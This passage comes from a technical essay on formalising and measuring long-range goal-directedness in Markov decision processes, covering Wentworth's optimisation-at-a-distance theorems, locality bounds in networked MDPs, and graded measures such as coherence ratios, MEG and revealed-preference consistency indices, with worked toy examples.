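*Uniform Turnpike Theorems for Finite Markov Decision Processes* shows that K* is finite for every fixed discount factor but, in all but exceptional processes, grows without limit as the discount factor approaches certain values. Piunovskiy's proof suggests that this happens because the loss Δ from choosing the wrong action is tiny close to a discount factor at which two actions tie, so W_k has to be extremely close to W_∞ before the theorem applies.

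These results limit what an observer can learn from early behaviour. When an agent discounts its near rewards and has many steps left, its choices may reveal nothing about what it wants at the end. Long horizons are also hard to detect, because an agent that plans a little more than K* steps ahead and replans after every step can act exactly like one that plans for ever.

### Agents with more than one motive

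Most people have both near and distant goals. In a comment on *Coherence of Caches and Agents*, Byrnes objected to the suggestion that a system either coherently pursues a long-term goal or is as uninteresting as a rock. His example was Bob, who wants to get out of debt eventually but also wants to act with honour and integrity at all times. Byrnes's essay *Consequentialism & Corrigibility* applies the idea to AI systems that would have goals for the future and also remain willing to accept correction.

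We can treat Bob's honour as a near reward and write his aim as u(s_T) + R, where R is the total near reward. Suppose that, from any given state and time, R varies by at most ρ between the best and the worst possible run. Let π be a policy that maximises the combined aim, and let π′ be one that maximises u alone. Since π is at least as good as π′ for the combined aim,

E[u | π′] − E[u | π] ≤ E[R | π] − E[R | π′] ≤ ρ.

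So, starting from any state, π is within ρ of optimal for the distant utility. This makes it ε-optimal in the earlier sense, with ε = ρ, so the bounds on reversals and cycles apply to it.

The bound depends on the total near reward, which can grow with the length of the process. If the reward can vary by 0.001 at each step, then after a thousand steps ρ may reach 1, the whole range of a utility between 0 and 1. Without discounting, a shaping bonus whose potential is zero at the end adds nothing to ρ, because its total is the same for every run from a given state.

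An agent may do much better than the bound guarantees. Suppose u(A) = 1 and u(B) = 0 in the two-state process, and the agent receives a reward of 0.5 whenever it stays. Over ten steps R can vary by 5, so the bound is uninformative. Yet the agent always finishes in A, because it gives up only one reward of 0.5 by moving there.

If Bob would never act dishonourably, however much money was at stake, the loss from a dishonourable act must be larger than anything he could gain by clearing his debts, so ρ is too large for the bound to be useful. We can instead remove the dishonourable actions from the process and ask whether Bob's policy is optimal for u among the policies that remain. In the number game, a player who holds 23 with two turns left and refuses to use the halving and tripling operation can reach at most 50, by adding 2 and then doubling. An observer who didn't know about the refusal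 would see the player finish on 50 when 76 was possible, but the same moves are optimal once that operation is removed from the game.

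## What does it mean for the goal to be far away in space?

A goal is far away in space when the agent's actions can affect it only through a long chain of other variables. Until now we have measured the distance from an action to its target in time steps. Wentworth's *Optimization at a Distance* uses a broader notion of distance that covers space as well as time. We can build a version for MDPs and prove a limit on how much an agent can affect distant things.

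### Layers between an action and its target

In a causal graph, arrows point to each variable from the variables that directly influence it. A layer is a set of variables that cuts the graph in two, so that one side can influence the other only through the layer. Two parts of the graph are far apart when many layers lie between them, one behind another. For the party planner, the layers between her order on Wednesday and the party on Saturday could be the state of the whole town at each hour in between.

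Distance here is measured in layers of variables rather than in metres. A reader of one of Wentworth's posts pointed out that starlight crosses light years and seems to arrive in a single hop. Wentworth answered that the light still passes through many layers of nearly empty space, each of which happens to transmit it almost perfectly. There are usually many ways to draw the layers, and we can always add another by copying the one before, so the number of layers is meaningful only once we fix the variables and time steps, as an MDP does.

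This notion of distance rules out the utility function that seemed to make a rock an optimiser. That function is defined over the rock's own actions, with no layers in between, so it isn't a distant goal. A distant goal would have to be a utility over other things, such as the rest of the room, which the rock hardly affects. A commenter on the post contrasted the rock with a child who soon empties a bowl of sweets.

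Another commenter thought it was easy to tell a rock from a person. Clumsy agents are harder to recognise because their mistakes can make goal-directed behaviour look aimless, and requiring the goal to be distant doesn't solve that problem.

### What survives a long chain

Let M₀ be what the agent does, and let M₁, M₂, … be successive layers, each of which depends only on the one before. The mutual information between M₀ and M_n measures how much we can learn about one from the other. It never rises as n grows and can't fall below zero, so it converges to a limit. For large n, each further layer therefore loses almost no information about M₀.

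Wentworth's Telephone Theorem describes what is left. (Its name comes from the game in which players whisper a message down a line.) What layer n tells us about M₀ is the probability distribution P(M₀ | M_n). In the limit of many layers, this distribution stays the same from one layer to the next:

P(M₀ | M_n) = P(M₀ | M_{n+1})

So any information that survives must be in a quantity that the layers conserve. In the whispering game, the words soon get scrambled, but the length of the message may survive. In a sealed box of gas, collisions quickly erase information about where each molecule was, while the energy, the volume and the number of molecules stay the same.

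A layer can carry information accurately even if no single part of it does. Suppose someone cuts two pieces of string to match an original, then two pieces to match each of those, and so on, with an independent error of about 1 mm in each cut. The error in any one string grows without limit over the rounds, but the average length of the 2ⁿ strings cut in round n has an error of only √(1 − 2⁻ⁿ) mm, which is always less than 1 mm.

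Wentworth concluded that an agent affects distant things only through a small summary of what it does. For example, a person's skin and hair constantly collide with air molecules, but these collisions hardly affect anything across the street except through the air's temperature and pressure. He proposed that we treat the contents of the summary as the agent's real actions, so that it matters less where we draw the agent's boundary. A driver may think of her car as part of herself, but the same summary reaches distant places whether or not we include the car.

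However, the theorem doesn't show that the summary is small. If every layer copies the one before, all of M₀ survives. Wentworth has conceded that he assumed that few quantities are conserved because of intuitions from physics, and that this may not hold in general. The theorem also describes the limit of infinitely many layers, so it gives no guarantee at any finite distance.

A weaker statement holds at every distance. If two actions a and b give a far variable X the same probability distribution, so that P(X | do(a)) = P(X | do(b)), then they have the same expected utility for every utility function on X. Many different actions may give X the same distribution.

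### Distance in an MDP

Wentworth didn't state his definition for MDPs, but we can do so if the state has several components and each one changes according to its surroundings. Qu, Wierman and Li (2019), in *Scalable Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Networked Systems*, study processes of this kind. The components are the nodes of a network, and

P(s(t+1) | s(t), a(t)) = Π P(s_i(t+1) | s_{N_i}(t), a_i(t))

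where N_i consists of node i and its neighbours, and the product runs over all the nodes. One of their examples is an epidemic. Each node is susceptible or infected, its chance of catching the disease depends on its infected neighbours, and an action such as vaccination directly affects only the node that takes it.

Qu and colleagues give every node its own agent. For a single agent, suppose only one node has an action. The distance of a component is then the smallest number of transitions an action needs to affect it. The agent's own node is at distance 1, its neighbours are at distance 2, and so on. If a health officer can vaccinate only in her own town and each step is a week, a town three roads away is at distance 4, so anything she does today will take at least four weeks to affect it.

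This works only if actions are local. Qu and colleagues note that in many factored MDPs a single global action affects every component, which puts every component at distance 1.

We call a policy a long-range maximiser at distance d if it is optimal from every state for some non-trivial utility that depends only on the final values of components at distance d or more. This is a special case of utility that depends only on chosen features, so we can check whether a policy meets the definition with the merged revealed-preference graph, or with the linear program when outcomes are random.

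Distance in space implies delay. An action at time t can't affect a component at distance d before time t + d, so the last d − 1 actions don't affect the utility. But a delayed goal can still be near in space. For example, someone may care only about whether their own stomach will be full in ten years.

To illustrate the restriction, suppose there are five lamps in a row. On each turn, the agent switches lamp 1 on or off, and lamps 2 to 5 each copy the lamp on their left. Lamp 5 is at distance 5, so in a game of ten turns its final state depends only on the agent's action on the sixth turn, or on the starting state if the agent starts acting after that turn. The columns of the table show which lamps the utility may depend on.

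| What the agent does with lamp 1 | All five lamps | Lamps 4 and 5 | Lamp 5 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always switches it on | passes | passes | passes |
| Changes it every turn | passes | passes | fails |
| Copies lamp 5, but switches lamp 1 on at the last turn | passes | fails | fails |
| Always copies lamp 5 | fails | fails | fails |

An agent that changes lamp 1 every turn leaves neighbouring lamps in different states, so its goal could be for lamps 4 and 5 to differ. But lamp 5 alone ends up on from some starting states and off from others, even though the agent could have reached either outcome, so on and off must have equal utility for that lamp. The third policy has a goal only for lamp 1, which is right next to the agent.

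### When distant effects fade

An agent that discounts its rewards can ignore most of what is far away. Consider the expected discounted reward at node i, when every agent acts only on its local surroundings and each reward lies between 0 and r̄. Qu and colleagues prove that changing the present states and actions of all nodes more than κ links away can change this total by at most

r̄ γ^(κ+1) / (1 − γ).

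*Scalable spectral representations for multi-agent reinforcement learning in network MDPs* (2024) gives a step-by-step proof, which relies on the delay. After t steps, what happens at node i depends only on the starting states and actions within t links of it. Rewards up to step κ are therefore the same whatever the distant nodes do, and rewards after step κ can't add up to more than the bound.

With γ = 0.9, nodes more than 10 links away can change the total by at most 31 per cent of its largest possible value, and nodes more than 50 links away by at most half of one per cent. With γ = 0.99, the limits are 90 and 60 per cent. *Mean-Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves a similar decay for distances between states instead of agents and attributes it to the same causes, discounting and local dependence. *Causality Meets Locality* (2025) uses the bound to justify estimating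 values from nearby nodes alone. Engineers like this property because the full table of values grows exponentially with the number of nodes. An agent trained this way ignores everything beyond its chosen radius.

A final-state utility has no discount factor, so delay alone doesn't weaken distant effects. In the row of lamps, the agent controls lamp 5 as fully as lamp 1, only later. Whether an effect fades depends on the process. Suppose that under some stationary policy, each component's distribution after k steps is within c′μᵏ of a fixed one, whatever its starting point, with μ below 1. If the utility depends on one component at distance d and lies between 0 and 1, a single change of action changes the expected utility by at most 2c′μ^(d−1). The agent may still have a distant goal, but each of its choices barely affects whether it achieves that goal.

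*Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Networked Systems with Average Reward* (2020) reports that this kind of fading is common in random processes without discounting. Its experiment used random transitions, policies and rewards for ten nodes in a line, and exact calculations showed that the values at one end depended exponentially less on nodes farther away. But random transitions mix the state a great deal, so the experiment is weak evidence about processes that preserve information well, such as the row of lamps.

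### Optimisation can't grow with distance

Wentworth measures optimisation in bits, by comparing what happens with what would have happened otherwise. Let p be the actual distribution of some variable, and let q be its distribution under a reference, for example if the agent had acted at random. The number of bits is the Kullback–Leibler divergence

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(x) log₂ (p(x) / q(x)).

Suppose a marble in a box is equally likely to be in any of 16 slots. If someone tips the box so that the marble is equally likely to land in any of the 4 lower slots, then p is four times q in each of those slots, which is two bits of optimisation.

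Wentworth proved that the number of bits never increases from one layer to the next. Write D(M_i) for the divergence at layer i. The proof assumes that only the agent differs between the two cases, so the probability of M_{i+1} given M_i is the same in both. We can split the divergence for both layers together in two ways:

D(M_i, M_{i+1}) = D(M_i) + 0

D(M_i, M_{i+1}) = D(M_{i+1}) + D(M_i | M_{i+1})

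The zero in the first line is the divergence of M_{i+1} given M_i. The last term in the second line is never negative. Therefore D(M_{i+1}) ≤ D(M_i).

For example, suppose the agent sets a bit to 1, and each layer flips it with probability 0.1. After n layers, the bit is 1 with probability (1 + 0.8ⁿ)/2. In the reference case, the bit is equally likely to start as 0 or 1, and it remains equally likely to be either after every layer.

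| Layers | Chance that the bit is 1 | Bits of optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 |
| 1 | 90% | 0.53 |
| 2 | 82% | 0.32 |
| 5 | 66% | 0.08 |
| 10 | 55% | 0.008 |

If the agent wants a 1 after ten layers, it should still set the bit to 1, but setting it to 0 now lowers its chance of success by only 11 percentage points.

If a utility lies between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits the advantage over the reference to √(D ln 2 / 2), where D is in bits, so few bits allow only a small gain. After five layers, the limit is 0.165, and an agent that wants a 1 nearly reaches it, with an advantage of 0.164.

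An agent can overcome the noise by using many routes at once. If it sets 101 separate bits to 1 and each passes through five noisy layers of its own, most of them will still be 1 at the end in more than 99.9 per cent of cases. The theorem still holds, because the agent applied 101 bits at the start and the majority result contains at most one bit. Wentworth compares optimisation at a distance to an array of small antennas whose signals add up to a strong beam.

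In an MDP the agent acts again at every step, so the bits applied to the state can grow over time. We then have to count the bits in all its actions. Comparing whole runs under the policy π and a reference policy π₀ gives

D(s_T) ≤ Σ E[ D(π(· | s_t) ‖ π₀(· | s_t)) ]

where the sum runs over the steps before T and the expected value is taken under π. In the number game, a player who doesn't randomise applies 2 bits per turn, compared with someone who picks one of the four operations at random. Over ten turns, that makes at most 20 bits. If the utility depends only on components at distance d or more, the last d − 1 actions add nothing, and an agent with k actions to choose from can apply at most (T − d + 1) log₂ k bits.

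### Compared with what?

The number of bits for a given behaviour depends heavily on the reference. Wentworth suggests several, including random outputs, an untrained version of a neural network and the first options that a search tries, and the theorem holds for all of them.

Suppose that in the reference case the bit always starts as 0, perhaps because nobody is controlling it. If an agent sets the bit to 1, the divergence is infinite, because that outcome has a reference probability of zero. After one noisy layer, the reference probability of a 1 is 0.1, and the divergence is 2.54 bits, compared with 0.53 bits for the random reference. If the reference agent also sets the bit to 1, the divergence is zero at every layer.

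The bits also don't measure how large or important an effect is. In a discussion of the theorem, someone imagined sending a server a short program, which takes few bits to specify, and thereby starting a superintelligence that reshapes the world. Wentworth replied that the sender hasn't chosen the superintelligence's goal, and would need more bits to do so.

A policy can score well on this measure without having a distant goal. In the two-state process, an agent that starts in A and always stays there is certain to finish in A, while an agent that moves at random finishes there half the time. *Always stay* therefore applies one bit to the final state, even though it isn't optimal for any non-trivial utility. If the process is equally likely to start in A or B, *Always stay* is equally likely to finish in either and applies no bits, while *Head for A* still applies one. The measure is therefore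 more informative about goals when we average over many starting states before comparing the distributions.

### Can a choice of code make anything an optimiser?

Wentworth's 2021 essay on description length, which he posted as johnswentworth just before *Optimization at a Distance* in the same series, measures optimisation against a goal instead of a reference. The goal is the earlier probability model, here called q, which gives better outcomes shorter descriptions. If p is the actual distribution of outcomes, the expected length of the description is

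−Σ p(x) log₂ q(x) = H(p) + D(p ‖ q)

where H(p) is the entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the outcome is. An optimiser can shorten the description by making the outcome more predictable or by making its distribution more like the model.

In the two-state process with u(A) = 1 and u(B) = 0, the model we gave earlier assigns probability 2/3 to A and 1/3 to B. An agent that always finishes in A has an expected description length of 0.585 bits, all of it divergence from the model. An agent that finishes in either state with equal probability needs 1.085 bits, of which 1 is entropy and 0.085 is divergence. The second agent's outcomes are closer to the model, but the first needs fewer bits in total because it removes the uncertainty. When an agent can't reduce the entropy, it maximises utility by making the world resemble the model as closely as it can.

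With infinitely many outcomes, the probabilities in the model may not add up to a finite number, for example when each extra paperclip adds the same utility. Wentworth then compares only differences in description length. An MDP with finitely many states doesn't have this problem.

keith_wynroe's objection, as we saw, was that we can take any system's distant effects and choose a code that makes them short. Another commenter replied that the choice of code is less free than it looks. Suppose that two universal computers each describe an outcome by the shortest program that produces it. The lengths then differ by at most the length of a program that lets one computer imitate the other. If a bizarre goal is very long in one code and short in the other, the translating program must itself be very long. The commenter guessed that an exact preference over the history of the universe might take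 2 to the power 10⁸⁰ symbols, so no physical system could use a code that made it short.

keith_wynroe wasn't persuaded. Two codes with a fairly short translator can still rank outcomes very differently. He also doubted that such a goal takes so many symbols to describe, since we could pick out some odd physical system that already exists, like a piece of rock drifting through space, and define the goal by what it does. If the argument counts the rock's "goal" as a natural one, he was happy to accept it, but it would then say nothing worrying about AI.

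I think keith_wynroe has the stronger argument, at least for MDPs. Five lamps have only 32 final states, so we can give each state any utility we like in a short table, and the argument about translating programs doesn't rule anything out. He also observed that fixing the code first amounts to restricting the possible goals, which is the same remedy as fixing the features before looking at the policy.

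Distance provides part of that restriction. If only lamp 5 counts, a code can give the shorter description to "on", to "off" or to neither. An agent that always copies lamp 5 fails under both codes that favour one state. A policy can be optimal for a contrived code only if the far variables contain enough information about what the agent did.

But a very faint record may be enough. Suppose that for each turn there is a distant bit that starts as 1 if the agent followed π and 0 if it didn't, and that each bit has passed through twenty layers that each flip it with probability 0.1. Following π raises the chance of a 1 from 49.4 to 50.6 per cent. If the utility is the number of these bits that are 1, π is the only optimal policy, whatever π is, because the definition sets no minimum for how much a choice must change expected utility.

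## How can the degree of long-range maximisation be measured?

We can measure the degree to which a policy is a long-range maximiser by how well some distant goal predicts its choices. The definition alone sorts policies into two classes, and when ten states can easily be reached from one another, it puts 99.96 per cent of policies in the same class. Researchers have proposed several graded measures, but most of them also raise a policy's score for pursuing nearby goals.

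### How often does a random reward produce the policy?

Xu, Ngo and Soto (2024), in *Measuring coherence of policies in toy environments*, compare two ways of drawing a policy. In one, every policy is equally likely. In the other, we draw a random reward between −1 and 1 for each transition and then solve the process for the best policy. The coherence of a policy π is

C(π) = P(π | random reward) / P(π | random policy).

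If C(π) is above 1, solving for a random reward produces π more often than chance does.

In the two-state process, each of the four stationary policies occurs by chance a quarter of the time. With γ = 0.9, the ratios depend on whether we attach the random rewards to states or to transitions.

| Policy | C, rewards on states | C, rewards on transitions |
|---|---|---|
| Always stay | 0 | 0.12 |
| Always move | 0 | 1.17 |
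| Head for A | 2 | 1.36 |
| Head for B | 2 | 1.36 |

In larger processes we can't simply count how often each policy turns up. Ten states and four actions already give about a million policies, and a tiny change in the rewards can change which one is best. Xu, Ngo and Soto therefore estimate the ratio indirectly. Toss a fair coin, and draw a policy by random reward if it lands heads and by chance if it lands tails. Let p be the probability that the coin landed heads, given that the policy drawn was π. By Bayes' theorem,

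p = ½P(π | random reward) / [½P(π | random reward) + ½P(π | random policy)].

The formula for 1 − p has the same denominator, with ½P(π | random policy) on top. Dividing one by the other gives

p / (1 − p) = C(π).

A classifier, a program that learns to sort examples into classes, can estimate p from many policies drawn in each way. For *Head for A* with rewards on transitions, the correct p is 0.58, so p/(1 − p) is 0.58/0.42, or about 1.4.

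### What the classifier learned

Xu, Ngo and Soto generated 10,000 deterministic processes with ten states, four actions and γ = 0.9. Every state had an action that left the agent where it was. They solved half of the processes and assigned random policies to the rest. Only k transitions had a reward, with k drawn uniformly from 1 to the total number of transitions. These sparse rewards were meant to favour simple goals.

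The classifier was not given the rewards. Its most useful feature was the number of states in which the policy stays put for ever, followed by the number of states within one step of those the policy visits, and then the time the policy takes to enter a loop. Solved policies stayed put less often and kept more states within reach. Combining the features raised accuracy by only 0.01 to 0.04, and a small neural network did no better than logistic regression, a much simpler method.

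The two-state process helps explain why staying put is a good clue. If the rewards for staying in A and staying in B are not nearly equal, the agent should leave the worse state. *Always stay* is therefore optimal only when the two rewards are nearly equal, which is rare when rewards are random.

Two other results were negative. The classifiers could not reliably distinguish policies solved for sparse rewards from policies solved for rewards on every transition, although sparse rewards should require looking farther ahead. And in processes with random transitions, 10,000 random rewards produced almost as many different best policies, with none appearing more than three times. Xu, Ngo and Soto took this to mean that the policies were roughly equally likely. This evidence is weak if these processes were as large as the others, because 10,000 draws from a million policies would seldom repeat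 one even if some policies were several times more likely than others.

### Credit for short-range aims

Wentworth objected that a reward at every step lets immediate payoffs explain a policy. He thought the natural check for long-range goals was the zero-reward Bellman equation, and he gave *Always move* as an example of a policy that fails it. With rewards on transitions, *Always move* has a ratio of 1.17, so it scores as more coherent than a random policy, even though it fits no non-trivial utility over final states.

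Xu, Ngo and Soto argue that myopic policies will nevertheless tend to score low. Suppose a policy takes action a in state s because a has the highest immediate reward. If a is also optimal, its reward must be very high, so many other policies that take a in s are optimal there too. The policy is only one of many, so its probability is low.

This argument applies to every policy, not only myopic ones, because any policy is one of many that take the same action in s. An agent that is rewarded for moving and looks one step ahead follows *Always move*, which has a ratio above 1. If we optimise for the random rewards with γ = 0, each of the four policies in the two-state process is equally likely to be best, so each has a ratio of exactly 1.

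Ngo accepted Wentworth's point and proposed a different measure. Draw a boundary around a part of the process that contains no rewards, and treat the ways out of it as terminal states. Then check three things:

- whether the policy always takes the shortest path to the terminal state it reaches;
- whether, for each pair of terminal states, there is a number k such that the policy always goes to one of them unless the path to the other is at least k steps shorter;
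- whether these pairs together rank all the terminal states.

The measure would allow a few contradictions. Reaching different terminal states from different starting points would not count as a contradiction, since several terminal states may be almost equally good.

The number k comes from discounting. If two exits carry positive prizes u(x) and u(y) and lie m and n steps away, an agent with discount factor γ prefers x when

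m − n < log(u(x)/u(y)) / log(1/γ).

With γ = 0.9 and a prize at x twice as large as the one at y, the right-hand side is 6.6, so k is 7. Discounting also requires the margins to add up, which Ngo's three checks do not. If k is 7 for x over y and for y over z, it must be 13 or 14 for x over z. An agent with k = 3 for x over z would pass all three checks, but no set of discounted prizes would explain its choices. The first check is also stricter than a final-state utility, which allows an agent to take longer than necessary as long as it arrives by time T.

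Another commenter suggested a measure that needs no rewards. It takes the policy's matrix of transition probabilities and adds up the absolute values of the real parts of its eigenvalues (numbers that determine how quickly the process settles). A low total means that the process settles quickly. In the two-state process this agrees with the theorem on final states, because the total is 1 for *Head for A* and *Head for B* and 2 for the other two policies. But the measure and the theorem can disagree in larger processes. A policy that cycles through four states forever has a total of 2, the same as a policy that leads every state to one of two final states and stays there.

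### A taxi that stays put

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, tried the ratio on Taxi, a standard test game for reinforcement learning with 500 states and six actions. The player picks up a passenger and delivers them to the right place. Taxi has far too many policies to sample evenly, so they instead trained 50 agents with random rewards on about 1 per cent of the states and 50 with random rewards on all of them. Their classifiers told the two groups apart with an error well below that of guessing.

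They then applied the classifiers to policies from outside the training data. Agents trained on the game's ordinary reward looked like agents with rewards everywhere, even though the ordinary reward is fairly sparse. Xu and Rivera suggest that this is because an agent can deliver the passenger only once, whereas an agent with random rewards can collect the same reward repeatedly by going in a loop.

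The most relevant test concerned Wentworth's definition. Xu and Rivera changed 70 to 80 of the trained agents' actions so that the taxi got stuck in loops and its policy was no longer optimal for any final-state utility. The classifiers' ratings hardly changed. The ratings also hardly changed when they replaced every action with a different one but kept the taxi still wherever it had been still before. Xu and Rivera concluded that the classifiers were measuring something else, such as how often the taxi stayed put.

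They also considered whether the definition was at fault. During training, they tracked how far the agent's stored values were from satisfying the Bellman equation with near rewards left out, and found that the gap grew. We should expect this in Taxi. If the stored values start at zero, the gap also starts at zero, and once the values are correct it equals the size of the near reward, which is a penalty of 1 for an ordinary move and 10 for an illegal pick-up or drop-off. So the gap measured the game's near rewards and is not evidence against the definition.

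In a further experiment, Xu and Rivera fine-tuned copies of the language model LLaMA-2-7B, scoring some on every token and others on only one or ten random tokens in each text. A classifier using the models' internal activations could tell these kinds of training apart, even on a second set of maths problems. But scoring random tokens does not give a model a goal for the end of the text, so the result concerns how sparse the training signal was rather than how far ahead the model plans.

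### How well does a goal predict the choices?

Maximum-entropy goal-directedness (MEG) compares a policy with the predictions of a hypothesis about its goal. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) bases MEG on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may attribute goals to a system to the extent that doing so helps us predict its behaviour.

The prediction should not assume that the agent is perfect. For each level of expected utility that an agent could achieve, we therefore take the most random policy that achieves it, meaning the one with the highest entropy. Call the set of these policies M(u). The score of π for a utility u is

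MEG(π, u) = max over π′ in M(u) of E[ Σ ( log π′(a_t | s_t) − log(1/k) ) ]

where the expected value is taken under π, the sum runs over the agent's decisions, and k is the number of actions. The score is the amount by which the goal improves on guessing at random.

For example, suppose a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and moves towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best prediction is that it will do so with probability 0.8, which scores 0.28 bits. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 1 bit, and so would one that always avoided it, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, so 1 bit is 0.69 on their scale.

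In an MDP with a final-state utility, the policies in M(u) come from a softened form of backward induction:

W(s, T) = u(s)

W(s, t) = (1/β) log Σ exp( β Σ P(s′ | s, a) · W(s′, t+1) )

where the outer sum runs over the actions and the inner one over the next states. The predicted probability of each action is proportional to exp(β × its expected W at the next step). If β is zero, the prediction is random. As β grows, the softened sum approaches a maximum and the second line becomes the zero-reward Bellman equation. The best β is the one at which the predicted policy earns the same expected utility as π, or as close to it as possible.

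Rescaling the utility changes β but not the MEG score. This avoids a problem with ε-optimality, where shrinking the utility could make any policy count as nearly optimal. MacDermott and colleagues also prove that the score is zero for anything the agent can't affect.

### Using a distant target

When we don't know the goal, we can choose some target variables and take the highest MEG score over all utility functions of those variables. If the target is the final state, MEG becomes a graded measure of long-range maximisation.

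The score can distinguish among policies that merely pass the test on final states. Suppose again that there are ten states, the agent can move from any state to any other, and one step remains. If the agent is equally likely to start in each state, the score is log₂ 10 minus the entropy of its final state.

| Where the policy sends the ten states | Long-range maximiser? | MEG in bits |
|---|---|---|
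| All to the same state | yes | 3.32 |
| Two to each of five states | yes | 1.00 |
| Two to one state, one to each of eight others | yes | 0.20 |
| Each to a different state | no | 0 |

A policy filled in at random almost certainly satisfies the definition, but it scores 0.77 on average, less than a quarter of the maximum.

We can also choose targets that are far away in space. In the row of five lamps, suppose all starting arrangements are equally likely and the game lasts ten turns. The scores in bits are as follows.

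| What the agent does with lamp 1 | All five lamps | Lamps 4 and 5 | Lamp 5 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always switches it on | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Changes it every turn | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Copies lamp 5, but switches lamp 1 on at the last turn | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Always copies lamp 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These policies score zero exactly where they failed the yes-or-no test. Here the scores also distinguish an agent that controls everything from one that controls only the nearest lamp.

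No row rises from left to right, and MacDermott and colleagues prove a general result that explains why. If the agent's decisions can affect a target X only through some variables S, the score for S is at least as high as the score for X. To prove this, they assign each value of S the expected utility of the X that follows from it, the same method we used to carry a distant utility back to the present. They conclude that a policy that scores well for a goal about next week must score at least as well for some goal about tomorrow.

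A high score for tomorrow is weak evidence that an agent has a distant goal, since an agent that cares only about tomorrow can score just as well. To measure a policy's range, we have to move the target further into the future and see how much of the score remains.

### Weak points of the score

Like the number of bits of optimisation, the score depends on where the process starts. *Always stay* scores 0 for the final state if the two-state process is equally likely to start in A or B, but 0.53 bits if it starts in A nine times out of ten. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge the general problem that two policies that differ in only one early choice may spend their time in different parts of the process and receive very different scores. Averaging over many starting states also helps with this problem.

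MacDermott and colleagues ran their experiments on a 4 by 10 grid in which the agent has to cross from one corner to another along the edge of a cliff, while wind sometimes pushes it towards the drop. The agent receives 10 in the goal, −10 on the cliff and −1 elsewhere. The researchers enlarged the goal from one square to a strip up to four squares long in each direction. For each goal size, they scored the optimal policy once against the true reward and once against the best utility that a neural network could find.

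| Length of the goal strip | Score for the true reward | Score for the best utility found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The scores are in natural-logarithm units. The first column of scores mostly falls because an easier goal is less impressive to achieve. The second stays high because the optimal agent always heads for the nearest goal squares, and a utility that rewards only those squares predicts its path better than the true reward does. The scores in the second column are lower bounds, since the search can get stuck before it finds the best utility. That probably explains why the first of them is below the score for the true reward.

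In another experiment, the agent chose at random with a fixed probability at each step and otherwise acted optimally. The best utility found scored 26.1 when that probability was 10% and 2.9 when it was 50%.

These results show that the method works on a small grid, but not that it detects distant goals, because the utilities applied to the square the agent occupied at each step. A long-range version would have to apply the utility only to the last square. The method also requires running other policies in the same environment, and the calculation may be impractical in large environments.

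The choice of target matters most. Every policy that doesn't randomise gets the maximum score when the target is its own actions, so scoring a language model on the text it writes would be pointless. If we overlook the variable an agent cares about, its score may be misleadingly low.

### Charging for complicated goals

Instead of restricting the target, we can penalise contrived utilities. Xu and Rivera describe a measure of this kind by Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher in the theory of agents. Leaving out the agent's model of its environment, it is

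g(π) = max over u of [ (length of the shortest policy that does at least as well as π for u) − (length of u) ]

where length means the length of the shortest computer program that describes the policy or the utility. The score is high if a short goal accounts for behaviour that is otherwise hard to describe. A utility of 1 for following π and 0 for anything else takes about as long to describe as π itself, so it contributes almost nothing.

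This answers part of keith_wynroe's objection that we can always choose a code to suit a system, but the lengths still depend on the programming language, and no algorithm can calculate them exactly. A system can also get full credit on this measure for pursuing simple goals that are close at hand, so to measure long-range maximisation we would have to limit u to distant variables here too.

### Counting contradictions

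Economists have long measured how badly shoppers' choices conflict, and we can adapt two of their indices to the revealed-preference graph. Sydney Afriat's efficiency index measures the size of the mistakes. A rejected bundle counts as evidence of a preference only if it cost less than some fraction e of what the shopper spent, and the index is the largest e at which the conflicts disappear. An index of 0.95 means, roughly, that the shopper wastes up to 5 per cent of her budget. The index of Martijn Houtman and J. Maks is instead the number of choices in the largest set that is free of conflict.

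An MDP has no prices, so we need another scale for Afriat's index. We can use the earlier convention that the largest difference in utility between final states available together is 1. The index is then 1 − ε*, where ε* is the smallest ε for which the policy is ε-optimal for some utility on this scale. To calculate ε*, we can solve one linear program for each pair of final states available together, setting their difference in utility to 1 and minimising ε, and take the smallest result.

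To compute the Houtman-Maks index, we find the smallest number of choices we would have to change to make the policy a long-range maximiser. The index is the share of choices left unchanged.

| Policy | Afriat's index | Houtman and Maks's index |
|---|---|---|
| *Always stay*, one step | 0 | 1/2 |
| Cookie over pizza, pizza over carrot, carrot over cookie | 0.5 | 2/3 |
| A cycle of 101 final states | 0.99 | 100/101 |
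| *Always stay*, ten steps | 0 | 19/20 |

The last row shows how counting choices can mislead. Over ten steps, the policy specifies 20 choices, one for each state at each time. Changing only the last choice in B, so that the agent moves to A, makes the whole policy optimal for u(A) = 1 and u(B) = 0. The policy therefore seems 95 per cent consistent, but an agent that starts in B loses everything it could have gained. A longer process would bring the figure even closer to 100 per cent. Afriat's index avoids this problem because it measures what the agent loses.

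Ties are also a problem for both indices. In the process with ten states and one remaining step, a policy that sends each state to a different one needs only one change to become a long-range maximiser, because it then never moves to one of the ten states. If we require a single best outcome, it needs nine changes. An index is therefore hard to interpret until we know what a random policy would score under the same requirement. The coherence ratio and MEG both include a comparison with chance, but for these indices we have to make it separately.
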